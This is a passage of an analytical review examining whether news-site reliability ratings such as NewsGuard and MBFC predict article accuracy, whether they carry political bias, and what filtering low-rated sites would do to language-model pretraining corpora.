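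The coders agreed with each other reasonably well, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They did not see the source's name when judging an article's politics, but the paper mentions no such precaution for accuracy. They also checked some claims against coverage in reputable outlets such as the *Washington Post*. If seeing names or relying on these outlets affected the accuracy verdicts, it probably pushed them towards the ratings, so neither is likely to explain the low agreement between verdicts and ratings.

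Other researchers have been more optimistic about site labels. *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (2021) cites two studies to show that a misinformation detector trained on them and tested on article labels suffers "negligible accuracy loss". Labels that work for training a detector may still not help a filter, which applies each label directly, so every wrong one deletes a sound article or lets in a flawed one. In training, the detector learns from thousands of examples, and wrong labels partly cancel out as long as they are not all wrong in the same way. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) treats site ratings as "weak labels" for single articles and posts, to be refined before use.

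### Health posts during the pandemic

Ratings predicted accuracy better in a study of COVID-19 posts. Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022), in *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, collected posts from March to May 2020 and sorted the linked sites by their scores from NewsGuard, MBFC or both. Sites counted as "not credible" if they scored 33 per cent or less or if MBFC listed them as questionable, and as "more credible" if they scored at least about 67 per cent or belonged to governments or universities. The researchers then coded 600 posts from each of five groups for egregious falsehoods, conspiracy theories or misleading use of data about the disease.

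| What the post linked to | Posts with misinformation |
|---|---|
| "Not credible" sites | about 20% |
| "Less credible" sites (between 33 and 67) | 8.5% |
| Unrated sites | 7.3% |
| "More credible" sites | 5.3% |
| Another post on the same platform | 5.2% |

Misinformation was 3.67 times as common in posts linking to "not credible" sites as in posts linking to "more credible" ones, but only about 117 of the 600 posts linking to "not credible" sites contained it. If a developer pooled the two groups and removed the "not credible" one, the filter would delete about 483 posts without misinformation along with the 117, and the share with misinformation would fall from about 12 to 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio in the pooled sample is about 1.7, compared with 1.17 in the study of political articles.

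Only the "not credible" group differed clearly from the "more credible" group. Misinformation rates for "less credible" and unrated sites were somewhat higher than for "more credible" sites, but neither difference was statistically significant. NewsGuard's threshold of 60 falls inside the "less credible" band, so a filter set there would remove many sites that performed about as well in this study as the sites it kept. A cutoff near 33 would have removed fewer sound posts for each piece of misinformation.

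Raters had scored 2.6 per cent of the domains in the whole set of posts, and these accounted for 47 per cent of the links. An allowlist would have excluded the other 53 per cent of links, even though misinformation was not much more common there. However, the unrated pages that people chose to share during a pandemic may be better than those a web crawler finds.

### Why the two studies disagree

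Much of the difference probably comes from which sites the researchers compared. Broniatowski's ratio of 3.67 compares the top of the scale with the bottom, excluding the middle, whereas Park's team divided all their sources into two groups. Ratings seem to predict accuracy best at the extremes, where raters also agree most.

The studies also defined flaws differently. In the political study, Park and colleagues marked an article as flawed if it exaggerated one major claim, while in the health study, Broniatowski and colleagues looked only for gross falsehoods and misuse of data. This helps explain why flaws were so much more common in the political study. It may also explain the wider gap between good and bad sites in the health study, if reputable outlets slant stories but rarely invent them. Broniatowski and colleagues judged the posts, not the articles behind them, so a false comment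 added by a user could count against a good site. They also counted news reports that repeated false claims, and found that "more credible" sites spread misinformation mainly by reporting on it or trying to debunk it. An article explaining that bleach does not cure COVID-19 is useful to a language model, so the true gap between the best and worst sites may be wider than 3.67 to 1.

Subject matter alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the two studies. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) used software to label about 51,000 pairings of a medical article with a fact-checked claim. The software labelled 22 per cent of pairings false when the article came from an unreliable source, and 17 per cent when it came from a reliable one. Those labels are less precise than human ones, but the gap is much closer to the political study's than to the one Broniatowski's team found.

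By either set of figures, filtering out low-rated sites reduces the share of flawed documents only slightly when those sites are rare. If they supply one document in twenty, the health study's rates for "not credible" and "more credible" sites imply a fall from 6.0 to 5.3 per cent. Park's rates imply a fall from 24.9 to 24.5 per cent. In both cases the developer would also lose sound documents amounting to 3 to 4 per cent of the collection. The filter has a larger effect in a data void, a topic on which a search returns mostly unreliable pages. If four in five of the available pages came from low-rated sites, the health study's rates imply that the flawed share would fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but only a fifth of the pages would remain.

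### Good and bad articles from the same outlet

Other article checks confirm that low-rated sites publish a good deal of accurate news. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) took the most popular article from each of five groups of American news sites on 31 weekdays between November 2019 and February 2020. Three of the groups consisted of low-quality sites, which supplied 93 of the 155 articles. Professional fact-checkers rated 102 articles true and 37 false or misleading, and could not settle the other 16. Even if all 53 articles not rated true came from low-quality sites, 40 of those sites' 93 articles, or 43 per cent, were rated true. Popular articles may not be typical of what these sites publish, though.

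Fact-checkers often disagree with one another too. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) used the same method of choosing articles across several experiments and reported an agreement score of 0.42 among their fact-checkers, which they acknowledged was quite low. No site rating could match conflicting verdicts perfectly, and some apparent failures of ratings are probably errors in the article checks.

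The most recent large test, from July 2026, worked in the opposite direction, from articles to sites. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, a third of which MBFC rated as low credibility, a third as medium and a third as high. A language model, Llama 3.3, compared each article with evidence from a Google search and classed it as factual, mixed or misleading. These verdicts correlated at 0.89 with the majority verdict of three human annotators. The model also checked for political bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. The researchers calculated the proportion of each site's articles that received each label, giving recent articles more weight, and fed the results into a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. Without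 using the sites' names, the tree matched MBFC's three-level credibility rating 88 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that MBFC's ratings reflect what sites publish, and not just their reputations. A filter has to do the reverse and infer an article's accuracy from its site's rating, which is much harder. Suppose that 10 per cent of one site's articles are flawed and 30 per cent of another's. Checking a hundred articles from each would almost always show which site was worse, but a single article from the worse site would still have a 70 per cent chance of being sound.

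Eldifrawi and colleagues found that the system misclassified no site with eight or more articles in their data. It rated Fox News as highly credible, although MBFC rates it as low, because the data contained only one Fox News article, which was neutral and factual. When the researchers instead showed GPT-5.5 up to five articles per site, it matched MBFC's rating only 59 per cent of the time. If a handful of articles can't identify a site's rating, the rating can't reveal much about each article.

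An outlet's accuracy varies partly by subject. Wikipedia's editors allow for this in their list, but Eldifrawi and colleagues concede that MBFC's ratings may miss it. In their sample, even CBS Sports had one mixed and one misleading article alongside 16 factual ones. The misleading article was about a proposed change to American football's kickoff rule. A developer building a medical chatbot would want to know how accurate each outlet is on medicine, but an overall score mostly reflects the articles the rater happened to read.

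Copying also makes a site's rating a weaker guide to the accuracy of its articles. If a low-rated site reprints a news agency's report word for word, the copy is as accurate as the original. The Drudge Report, which mainly links to other outlets' stories, had a low rating in the political study, but coders found 11 of its 12 articles sound. A developer loses little by filtering out copies if the originals stay in the collection, but loses more if the original publisher charges for access or blocks AI companies' crawlers. But low-quality sites also often re-use one another's stories, as Aslett and colleagues note. Removing those sites can therefore delete many copies of one falsehood at once.

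### Accurate reporting that supports false beliefs

A reliable site can also publish an article that leaves readers with a false belief even though every sentence in it is true. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2022 *Washington Post* story headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but it did not mean that vaccines had stopped working. Suppose that 80 per cent of people are vaccinated and that vaccination cuts the risk of death by 70 per cent. There would then be 24 deaths among the vaccinated for every 20 among the unvaccinated, because there are four times as many vaccinated people. The *Post* later changed the headline.

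To find out how common such uses are, Goel's team studied links that about 450,000 American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They classed a site as fake news if NewsGuard had found that it regularly published false content. They identified mainstream articles that people who shared fake news were unusually likely to share, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets. Software reduced each text to short statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles", and counted those that also appeared repeatedly in fake news or in claims that fact-checkers had rejected.

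The articles popular with sharers of fake news contained an average of 0.94 of these statements, compared with 0.58 in the others. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers allowed for the political leanings of each article's audience. Goel and colleagues call the statements "potentially misleading" because the software cannot tell whether they are true, and an article that debunks a false claim may contain the same words. The study therefore does not measure how often mainstream articles are flawed, but it does show that people promoting false stories can find useful material on sites that would pass almost any filter.

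In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of such material on vaccination. In experiments with a total of 18,725 participants, they measured how headlines from 130 stories about vaccines each changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then predicted the effect of 13,206 links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the American vaccine rollout, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who saw the link.

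MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. Flagged stories reduced intentions more per view, but they drew only 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views. The most-viewed link was an article from a well-regarded outlet about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

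The 46-fold figure compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, so it does not show that mainstream sites are less accurate than low-rated ones. Low-rated sites published some of both kinds. They drew 5.1 per cent of all views, far more than flagged stories did, so some of those views must have gone to unflagged stories. The figure also depends on audience size, which matters less for a language model. In pretraining, an article that 50 million people read counts once unless other sites copy it. Retrieval is closer to the Facebook case, because search engines tend to favour prominent pages from well-known outlets.

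The article about the doctor did say the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people who see a headline on social media probably never click through to the article. A filter based on site ratings would have kept that article. Whether it misled a chatbot would depend partly on whether the retrieval software passed the model the whole text or only the headline and a short extract.

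## Whether the ratings are politically biased

Right-leaning sites get much lower scores than left-leaning ones. At least part of the gap probably reflects how the sites behave, because panels of ordinary people, even all-Republican panels, find a similar pattern. But bias against conservative outlets could still account for some of the gap, and most studies of the subject could not have detected it.

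### The difference between skew and bias

Political skew is a difference in average ratings between left-leaning and right-leaning sources, whatever its cause. Political bias is a difference in ratings between equally accurate sources that is due to their politics. Suppose that a rater scores sites by their accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100 and then, knowingly or not, deducts *b* points from every right-leaning site. If the average accuracy is *A*<sub>L</sub> on the left and *A*<sub>R</sub> on the right, then

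skew = (*A*<sub>L</sub> − *A*<sub>R</sub>) + *b*.

Anyone with the ratings can calculate the skew, but they cannot tell how much of it is *b* without measuring accuracy separately. Four invented cases show why:

| Invented case | Accuracy, left | Accuracy, right | Deduction from right-leaning sites | Average score, left | Average score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference only | 80 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
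| Unequal treatment only | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Both | 80 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Bias without skew | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The first three cases all have a 20-point gap. A filter with a threshold of 70 would remove less accurate sites in the first case, but in the second it would remove sites just as accurate as the ones it kept. In the last case, the rater is biased even though the averages are equal.

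Averages also depend on which sites a rater chooses to score. If a rater sought out obscure hoax sites on the right but only well-known outlets on the left, the average for right-leaning sites would fall even if every score were correct.

A rater can apply its criteria evenly and still mark down accurate conservative sites. If right-leaning sites hide their owners more often, they will lose more points for it, however accurate their stories are. That isn't bias in the strict sense, since a left-leaning site with a hidden owner would lose the same points, but a filter based on the ratings would still discard accurate pages from the right-leaning sites.

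### How large the gap is

In NewsGuard's database, right-leaning sources average 26.4 points and left-leaning ones 60.6, just above the usual threshold of 60, according to Lühring and colleagues. Both averages are below the 63.6 for the whole database, so sources with a political label score worse on average than those without one. NewsGuard gives a political label to only 33.4 per cent of its sources, most of them American, although the labels agreed 83 per cent of the time with manual coding and with MBFC. The left-right comparison is probably a better guide to openly partisan sites than to newspapers with a mild slant.

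Better-known outlets show a smaller gap between left and right. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, looked up the NewsGuard scores of outlets that the company AllSides had classified by political leaning. Left-leaning outlets averaged 91 and right-leaning ones 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. Left-leaning sources also score higher in Germany and Austria, where their average is nearly twice that of right-leaning sources, according to Complexity Science Hub.

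### Evidence that the gap reflects conduct

Lühring doubts that NewsGuard is biased against conservative sources in choosing or scoring sites. She argues that many small, highly partisan American sites lack the editorial practices and openness that NewsGuard's criteria reward, and that more of these sites are on the right. Her team saw no political pattern among the news sites it found missing from the database, which makes a biased choice of sites less likely.

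Her explanation accounts for the lost points but does not show that the sites are less accurate. The headline of Complexity Science Hub's summary, "Study Finds No Bias Against Conservative News Outlets", overstates the evidence because the team examined the ratings but did not check the sites' articles.

Some evidence that is independent of reliability ratings suggests that reporting habits differ with the politics of an outlet's audience. Pew Research Center's *News outlets with right-leaning audiences used fewer types of sources* compared those outlets' coverage of Joe Biden's early days as president with coverage by outlets whose audiences were left-leaning or mixed. Using fewer types of sources may mean weaker reporting, though an article with a single source can still be accurate.

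Lühring also points to research showing that misinformation circulates more on the right. Much of this research cannot test the ratings for bias because it uses ratings to define misinformation. In *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020) studied about 15,000 Twitter accounts and found that more partisan users linked more to low-quality sites. The correlation was 0.69 on the right and 0.64 on the left. But human judges drew up the list of low-quality sites, and the researchers acknowledged that it might reflect those judges' bias.

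In *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, the Lasser team repeated its analysis of the links American politicians shared, using a database compiled independently of NewsGuard. The share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 per cent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 per cent in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1 per cent. The second database therefore supports NewsGuard's ratings, but only a little, because the two could share a bias.

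### Ratings by politically balanced crowds

A better test is to compare the fact-checkers' scores with politically balanced ratings from laypeople. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, ran two experiments, with 1,010 and 970 participants, who rated their familiarity with and trust in the same 60 news sites that the eight professional fact-checkers had scored. When the researchers balanced the participants' ratings politically, the results correlated with the fact-checkers' scores at 0.90. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, cite this result and a similar one for NewsGuard to argue that ideological bias is unlikely to explain the lower ratings of right-leaning outlets.

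A high correlation is weaker evidence against bias than it looks, because even a substantial bias would barely reduce it. For example, the quality of sites might have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points, and raters might deduct 20 points from every right-leaning site. If half of the sites lean right and quality is unrelated to politics, the biased scores will still correlate with the true ones at 0.95. The 60 sites ranged from mainstream newspapers to fake-news sites, and differences in quality that large can hide a moderate political penalty.

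*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether neutral rules could have led to more suspensions of conservatives, by studying 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. The researchers used site ratings from professional fact-checkers, a politically mixed group of laypeople, and Republicans alone, as Flam explained in a column for Bloomberg Opinion. Pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as pro-Biden users, but they also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy sites, by either the mixed group's ratings or the Republicans' ratings, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The researchers found similar patterns in data from 16 countries.

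The Republican panels matter most here, because a balanced crowd is neutral only if both parties favour their own side equally. Suppose two outlets are equally accurate. Democrats give the left-leaning one 80 and the right-leaning one 20, while Republicans give them 40 and 60. The balanced averages are 60 and 40, a 20-point gap despite equal accuracy. Trust in the news is lopsided in practice. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to use and trust a number of the 30 major news sources it asked Americans about. Hostility to conservatives is a poor explanation for distrust among Republicans.

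Republicans may still distrust a site because they have never heard of it. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from participants who did not know the source, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad, so much of its success came from people distrusting unfamiliar names. An accurate but obscure conservative site would get low ratings from such a crowd, and perhaps also from a professional rater who expects a masthead and a corrections page.

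Evidence from individual posts avoids the problem of unfamiliar sites. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes, a system on X in which a post counts as misleading only when a diverse group of users agrees that it is. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. This makes it more plausible that the two sides really differ in how much misinformation they share, but because the study measured posts, it does not show whether any outlet's score is fair.

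### The critics' comparisons and NewsGuard's replies

The 25-point gap between well-known outlets does not by itself show bias, though the MRC treats it as evidence of bias. The two groups of outlets are not alike, since one includes *USA Today* and the *Washington Post* and the other includes the Daily Wire. In October 2026 the MRC extended its criticism to Ad Fontes. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, compared the outlets that the two news services featured with those that the raters scored as highly reliable. The two sets would likely overlap even if the news services and the raters simply preferred reliable outlets, so this comparison is also weak evidence of bias.

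Criticism of individual ratings is harder to dismiss. NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged* reports that *USA Today* kept its perfect score after an internal audit found that one of its reporters had apparently quoted invented people. NewsGuard's criteria allow this because they reward publishers for correcting errors and penalise false content only at a "significant level". To show bias, a critic would need to find a conservative outlet that lost points for a similar scandal it had handled in the same way.

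The comparison with Chinese state media has drawn the most attention. Sibarium reported in June 2026 that the state-owned *China Daily* and China Global Television Network each scored 44.5, while One America News Network scored 22.5, Newsmax 20 and The Federalist 17.5. NewsGuard's Matt Skibinski accused him of cherry-picking and said that Fox News, the *New York Post* and many other right-leaning sites score much higher than *China Daily*.

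A single pass-or-fail criterion, on false content, accounts for 22 of the 24.5 points that separate *China Daily* and Newsmax. *China Daily* passed it, although NewsGuard says in its review that the paper has published misleading content about the persecution of the Uyghurs. Skibinski said that the paper did not publish false claims often enough to fail, and that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that China's control of information could therefore hide some falsehoods, but considered this standard better than guessing.

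This weakness favours countries that censor the press and has little to do with left and right. Its effect depends on how a developer uses the scores. A filter that requires a score of at least 60 would exclude both *China Daily* and Newsmax, while weighting sources by score would give *China Daily* more influence than Newsmax.

The judgments against Newsmax are more relevant to political bias. One claim that NewsGuard counted as false came from a safety consultant whom Newsmax interviewed about the death of Renée Good in Minneapolis. The consultant concluded from video that Good had been "accelerating directly toward" an immigration agent, but analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* contradicted this. If raters settle disputed events by consulting large newspapers, they will repeat those newspapers' mistakes and penalize outlets that contradict them.

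Critics cite two stories that prominent outlets first dismissed and later took seriously. One is the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and the other is the *New York Post*'s 2020 report on a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested at the time that the laptop story was a "hoax". Crovitz (2024), in *NewsGuard Response to Brendan Carr Letter*, replied that the company had never lowered a site's score for publishing the laboratory theory. He also said that NewsGuard had criticised only those reports on the laptop that called it a Russian operation or denied that it was Hunter Biden's. The MRC objects that Politico, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post* kept perfect scores after dismissing the laptop story. Both accounts can be true because an analyst can criticise a story in the written review without failing the site on any criterion.

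NewsGuard has also made at least one mistake about a conservative outlet. In its review of the *Washington Free Beacon*, it said that the site had occasionally published false information and gave one example, a story about voter-registration software in hospitals. When Sibarium presented two web pages that supported the story, Skibinski removed the example but did not admit an error. The example had not affected the score, and one mistake is little evidence of bias without a count of similar mistakes about liberal outlets.

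Sibarium also reported that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers donated to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, compared with six who donated to Republicans. Brill says he has never donated to a politician, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Donations are a reason to check the ratings more carefully, but they can't show which ratings are wrong.

NewsGuard defends itself by pointing to conservative outlets that it rates above liberal ones. Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), filed in its dispute with federal regulators, lists Fox News over MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* over the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* over the *Daily Kos*. The petition adds that Consortium News, a left-wing site, has also accused NewsGuard of bias, in a lawsuit that a court dismissed. These examples rule out a blanket preference for the left, but not a smaller bias that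 takes several points off conservative outlets' scores. Even after such a deduction, a conservative outlet would still score higher than a much less accurate liberal rival.

According to InfluenceWatch, NewsGuard answered the MRC's study by noting that it gives the group's website a high score. That reply does not help much, because the MRC runs NewsBusters, where coders in the study by Park and colleagues found 41 per cent of the articles flawed. If the high rating was a mistake, it favoured a conservative site.

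### What would settle the question

A direct test would pair left-leaning outlets with right-leaning ones that match in size, age, country, subjects and type of publication. Researchers would draw articles from each at random and remove the outlet's name, bylines and anything else that identified the source. Fact-checkers of differing politics would then judge the articles' accuracy. If left-leaning outlets still had higher reliability ratings than right-leaning outlets of equal measured accuracy, the difference would be an estimate of *b*.

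The researchers would have to decide whether to match the outlets on transparency and corrections as well. Doing so would test whether analysts apply NewsGuard's criteria evenly. Matching on accuracy alone would test whether accurate outlets receive equal overall scores whatever their politics, which matters more to a developer. Hiding names would not completely hide an article's politics, because its topic and vocabulary often reveal them.

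A convincing study would need dozens of pairs of outlets, not a handful of famous ones. If about 30 per cent of the articles at both outlets in a pair are flawed and checkers read 100 from each, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 13 percentage points in the share found to be flawed.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Park and colleagues checked articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but they did not match the outlets or report hiding outlet names from the coders who judged accuracy. Their results do not suggest a bias against the right, since highly rated outlets on the right did worse than highly rated outlets on the left.

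In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, professional fact-checkers and laypeople judged the same 207 articles from links posted on Facebook. The researchers chose the articles to test whether crowds could help platforms find misinformation, and did not pair outlets by politics. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a much larger collection that might support a first attempt at such pairing, but a language model judged those articles, and its judgments may be politically biased.

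### Skews by country, language, size and subject

A filter can also favour some countries over others. Because American sites score lower on average than German ones, a single worldwide threshold would remove far more of the American press than of the German press. Raters also treat censorship in opposite ways. NewsGuard's rule on evidence can raise the score of a state newspaper whose claims nobody can check, whereas MBFC deducts credibility points from outlets in countries that restrict the press.

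Language matters most for an allowlist. More than 11,000 of the roughly 12,300 sources in NewsGuard's database in 2024 came from nine countries whose main languages are English, French, German and Italian. Lühring and colleagues could check every German-language source by hand because there were only 406. An allowlist based on that database would keep very little in Hindi or Arabic, however accurate the pages were.

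Small outlets are at a disadvantage partly because NewsGuard chooses most sites by their traffic and MBFC adds credibility points for traffic. But small outlets do not necessarily get low NewsGuard scores. According to Complexity Science Hub, local news has the highest ratings of any category in Austria, Germany, France and Italy, and is rated very highly in all nine countries studied.

Sources that cover health score lower in every country. Their average is just above 50 in Germany and significantly lower in the United States, which Lühring suggests may be connected with disputes over COVID-19 vaccines. A filter set at 60 would therefore probably remove a much larger share of health sites than of local news sites. A developer may want this, since ratings predicted misinformation better in posts about COVID-19 than in political articles.

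## Removing low-rated sites from pretraining data

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the truthfulness of the same model pretrained with and without low-rated sites, so the fourth premise is untested for training. Related experiments suggest that the average effect would be small, mainly because rated sites supply little of the training text. The effect could be larger on subjects where unreliable sites supply much of it.

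### How developers filter a web corpus

Most openly documented training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how the models' training corpus, Dolma 3, was built. Its web pages come from 104 Common Crawl releases and run to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left |
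|---|---|
| Pages extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for address, length, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The first filter removes pages whose addresses match a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Software then deletes pages that are very short or very long, consist largely of symbols, repeat themselves, contain common spam phrases or have no English text. Removing duplicates cuts the number of remaining pages by three quarters.

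Next, one classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics and another scores their quality. The developers trained the quality classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from chatbot conversations and answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation, whether or not it is correct. To choose the mix of topics, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixes and compared them on mathematics, code and question answering. They could also include the best-scoring pages more than once.

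None of the steps the developers describe uses a news reliability rating. Other recent pipelines look similar. *K2-V2* (2025) lists URL filtering, language identification, cleaning and duplicate removal for another open model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a set of Portuguese models, reports using the public blocklist blackweb to exclude "low-quality or inappropriate websites".

A developer could easily add ratings, because the blocklist already works by web address. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) provides a free list of 2,672 low-credibility domains, built partly from the Iffy index and designed for browser extensions. The list includes satire, so a developer would need to decide whether to remove satire along with hoaxes.

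The rating filter should come before the removal of duplicates. When Olmo's software finds near-copies, it keeps the one that Common Crawl collected last, regardless of the site. If a low-rated site reprinted a news agency's story, the software might keep the reprint and remove the original. Filtering by rating after that step would remove the reprint too, and the corpus would lose the story altogether.

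### Whether quality classifiers already do the job

The best-known test suggests that quality classifiers don't already remove unreliable sites, so reliability ratings could add something. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The researchers used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets that MBFC rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets that it rated low. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (*p* = 0.085), although a sample that large would probably have revealed even a modest difference.

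The filter responded to subject and style instead. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Longer articles and those without "I", "we" or "you" also scored higher. A partisan site that publishes long, formal articles about elections is therefore likely to pass. The test compared outlets, so it does not show how many false articles get through.

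Olmo's classifier learned from different examples, but its training doesn't directly reward accuracy. *CORTEX* (2026) compares web corpora and lists two widely used ones, C4 and DCLM, as having no assessment of factual accuracy. Olmo's filtering closely follows DCLM's. Some developers have begun to check accuracy page by page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores every document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density and several other qualities, then keeps the documents with high combined scores. The pipeline also filters by web address, but only to block malicious domains.

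### How much text a rating filter would reach

Reliability ratings cover only a tiny share of websites. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted between 45.0 and 50.7 million domains in monthly Common Crawl data from late 2024. The aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues covers 11,520 domains, or roughly one in 4,000.

Rated news sites make up a much larger share of the text than of the domains, because a few sites publish a great deal. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl (tokens are words or fragments of words), *Organize the Web* (2025) found about 18,500 domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. Many rated news sites probably belong to the first group.

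A study of publishers' opt-outs gives a rough idea of how much text news sites supply. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) first removed every site that barred AI crawlers from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They then removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for about 4 per cent of the remaining tokens. Those publishers therefore supplied at least 3.7 per cent of the original text. Their share could reach 11.7 per cent only if every site in the first group belonged to them, and many of those were science and medical sites.

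The rated domains outnumber those publishers ten to one, but most are smaller. Suppose that they supply 10 per cent of a corpus. The next step is to estimate how much of that falls below a threshold:

| Rater | Sites counted | Low-rated sites | Share | Implied share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, below 60 | just over 6,000 | 2,534 | 42% | 4.2% |
| MBFC, "low" or "very low" factual reporting | 4,076 | 1,003 | 25% | 2.5% |

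The NewsGuard count comes from *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), and the MBFC count from *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025). The last column assumes that low-rated sites publish as much text per site as the others. If they publish less, the true figures are lower. Based on the gaps between low-rated and high-rated sources in the political and health studies described earlier, a filter that removed 3 per cent of the corpus would lower the share of flawed documents by only 0.2 to 0.4 of a percentage point.

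Three per cent of the 4.51 trillion web-page tokens in Dolma 3's final mix would be about 135 billion tokens, more than Fan's team used to train an entire model. That text would also be concentrated in politics, health and current events, so removing it could change the training data about an election or a vaccine by much more than 3 per cent.

Outside English, the filter would often remove little, because much of the text comes from sites that news ratings aren't useful for judging. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus covering 1,868 language-script combinations. In about 70 per cent of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects.

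### What happens when researchers remove part of a corpus

Fan's experiment is the closest to a direct test, although it removed reputable publishers too. The researchers trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They trained the first on the full corpus, the second without sites that barred AI crawlers, and the third without those sites or 1,158 news publishers. The models averaged 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 per cent, respectively, on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Removing the news publishers did not lower scores even on questions about political claims checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

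Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to republishing. In the full corpus, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a *New York Times* page, and 0.267 per cent still did after the opted-out sites were removed. Blocking a domain does not remove copies of its text from other domains, so blocking a low-rated site would leave copies of any false story that had spread from it to unrated blogs.

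However, the models were small and scored only about 32 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25 per cent, so their scores may not show what was lost by removing the sites. The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on questions built from facts that someone had altered to deceive, and the researchers suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such changes. The opted-out sites also included scientific and medical publishers, so the missing news may not fully explain the result.

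Older experiments show why a developer should not assume that a filter will help. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of the same size on versions of two public corpora, then fine-tuned them for particular tasks. Removing the 9 per cent of C4 that a classifier rated lowest in quality raised question-answering scores by 2.5 per cent on average. A stricter filter that removed 54 per cent raised them by only 0.7 per cent and lowered scores on questions about books by 6.7 per cent. Filtering out toxic pages (those with insults, threats or obscenity) lowered question-answering scores on average, by 2.7 per cent when it removed 39 per cent of the corpus.

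Longpre and colleagues could not predict these effects from the features of the text they removed. Books and Wikipedia had high quality scores, for instance, but quality filtering improved performance most on questions about academic and biomedical subjects. Results for one kind of filter are therefore weak evidence about another, and the researchers did not train any of their 28 models on data filtered by site ratings.

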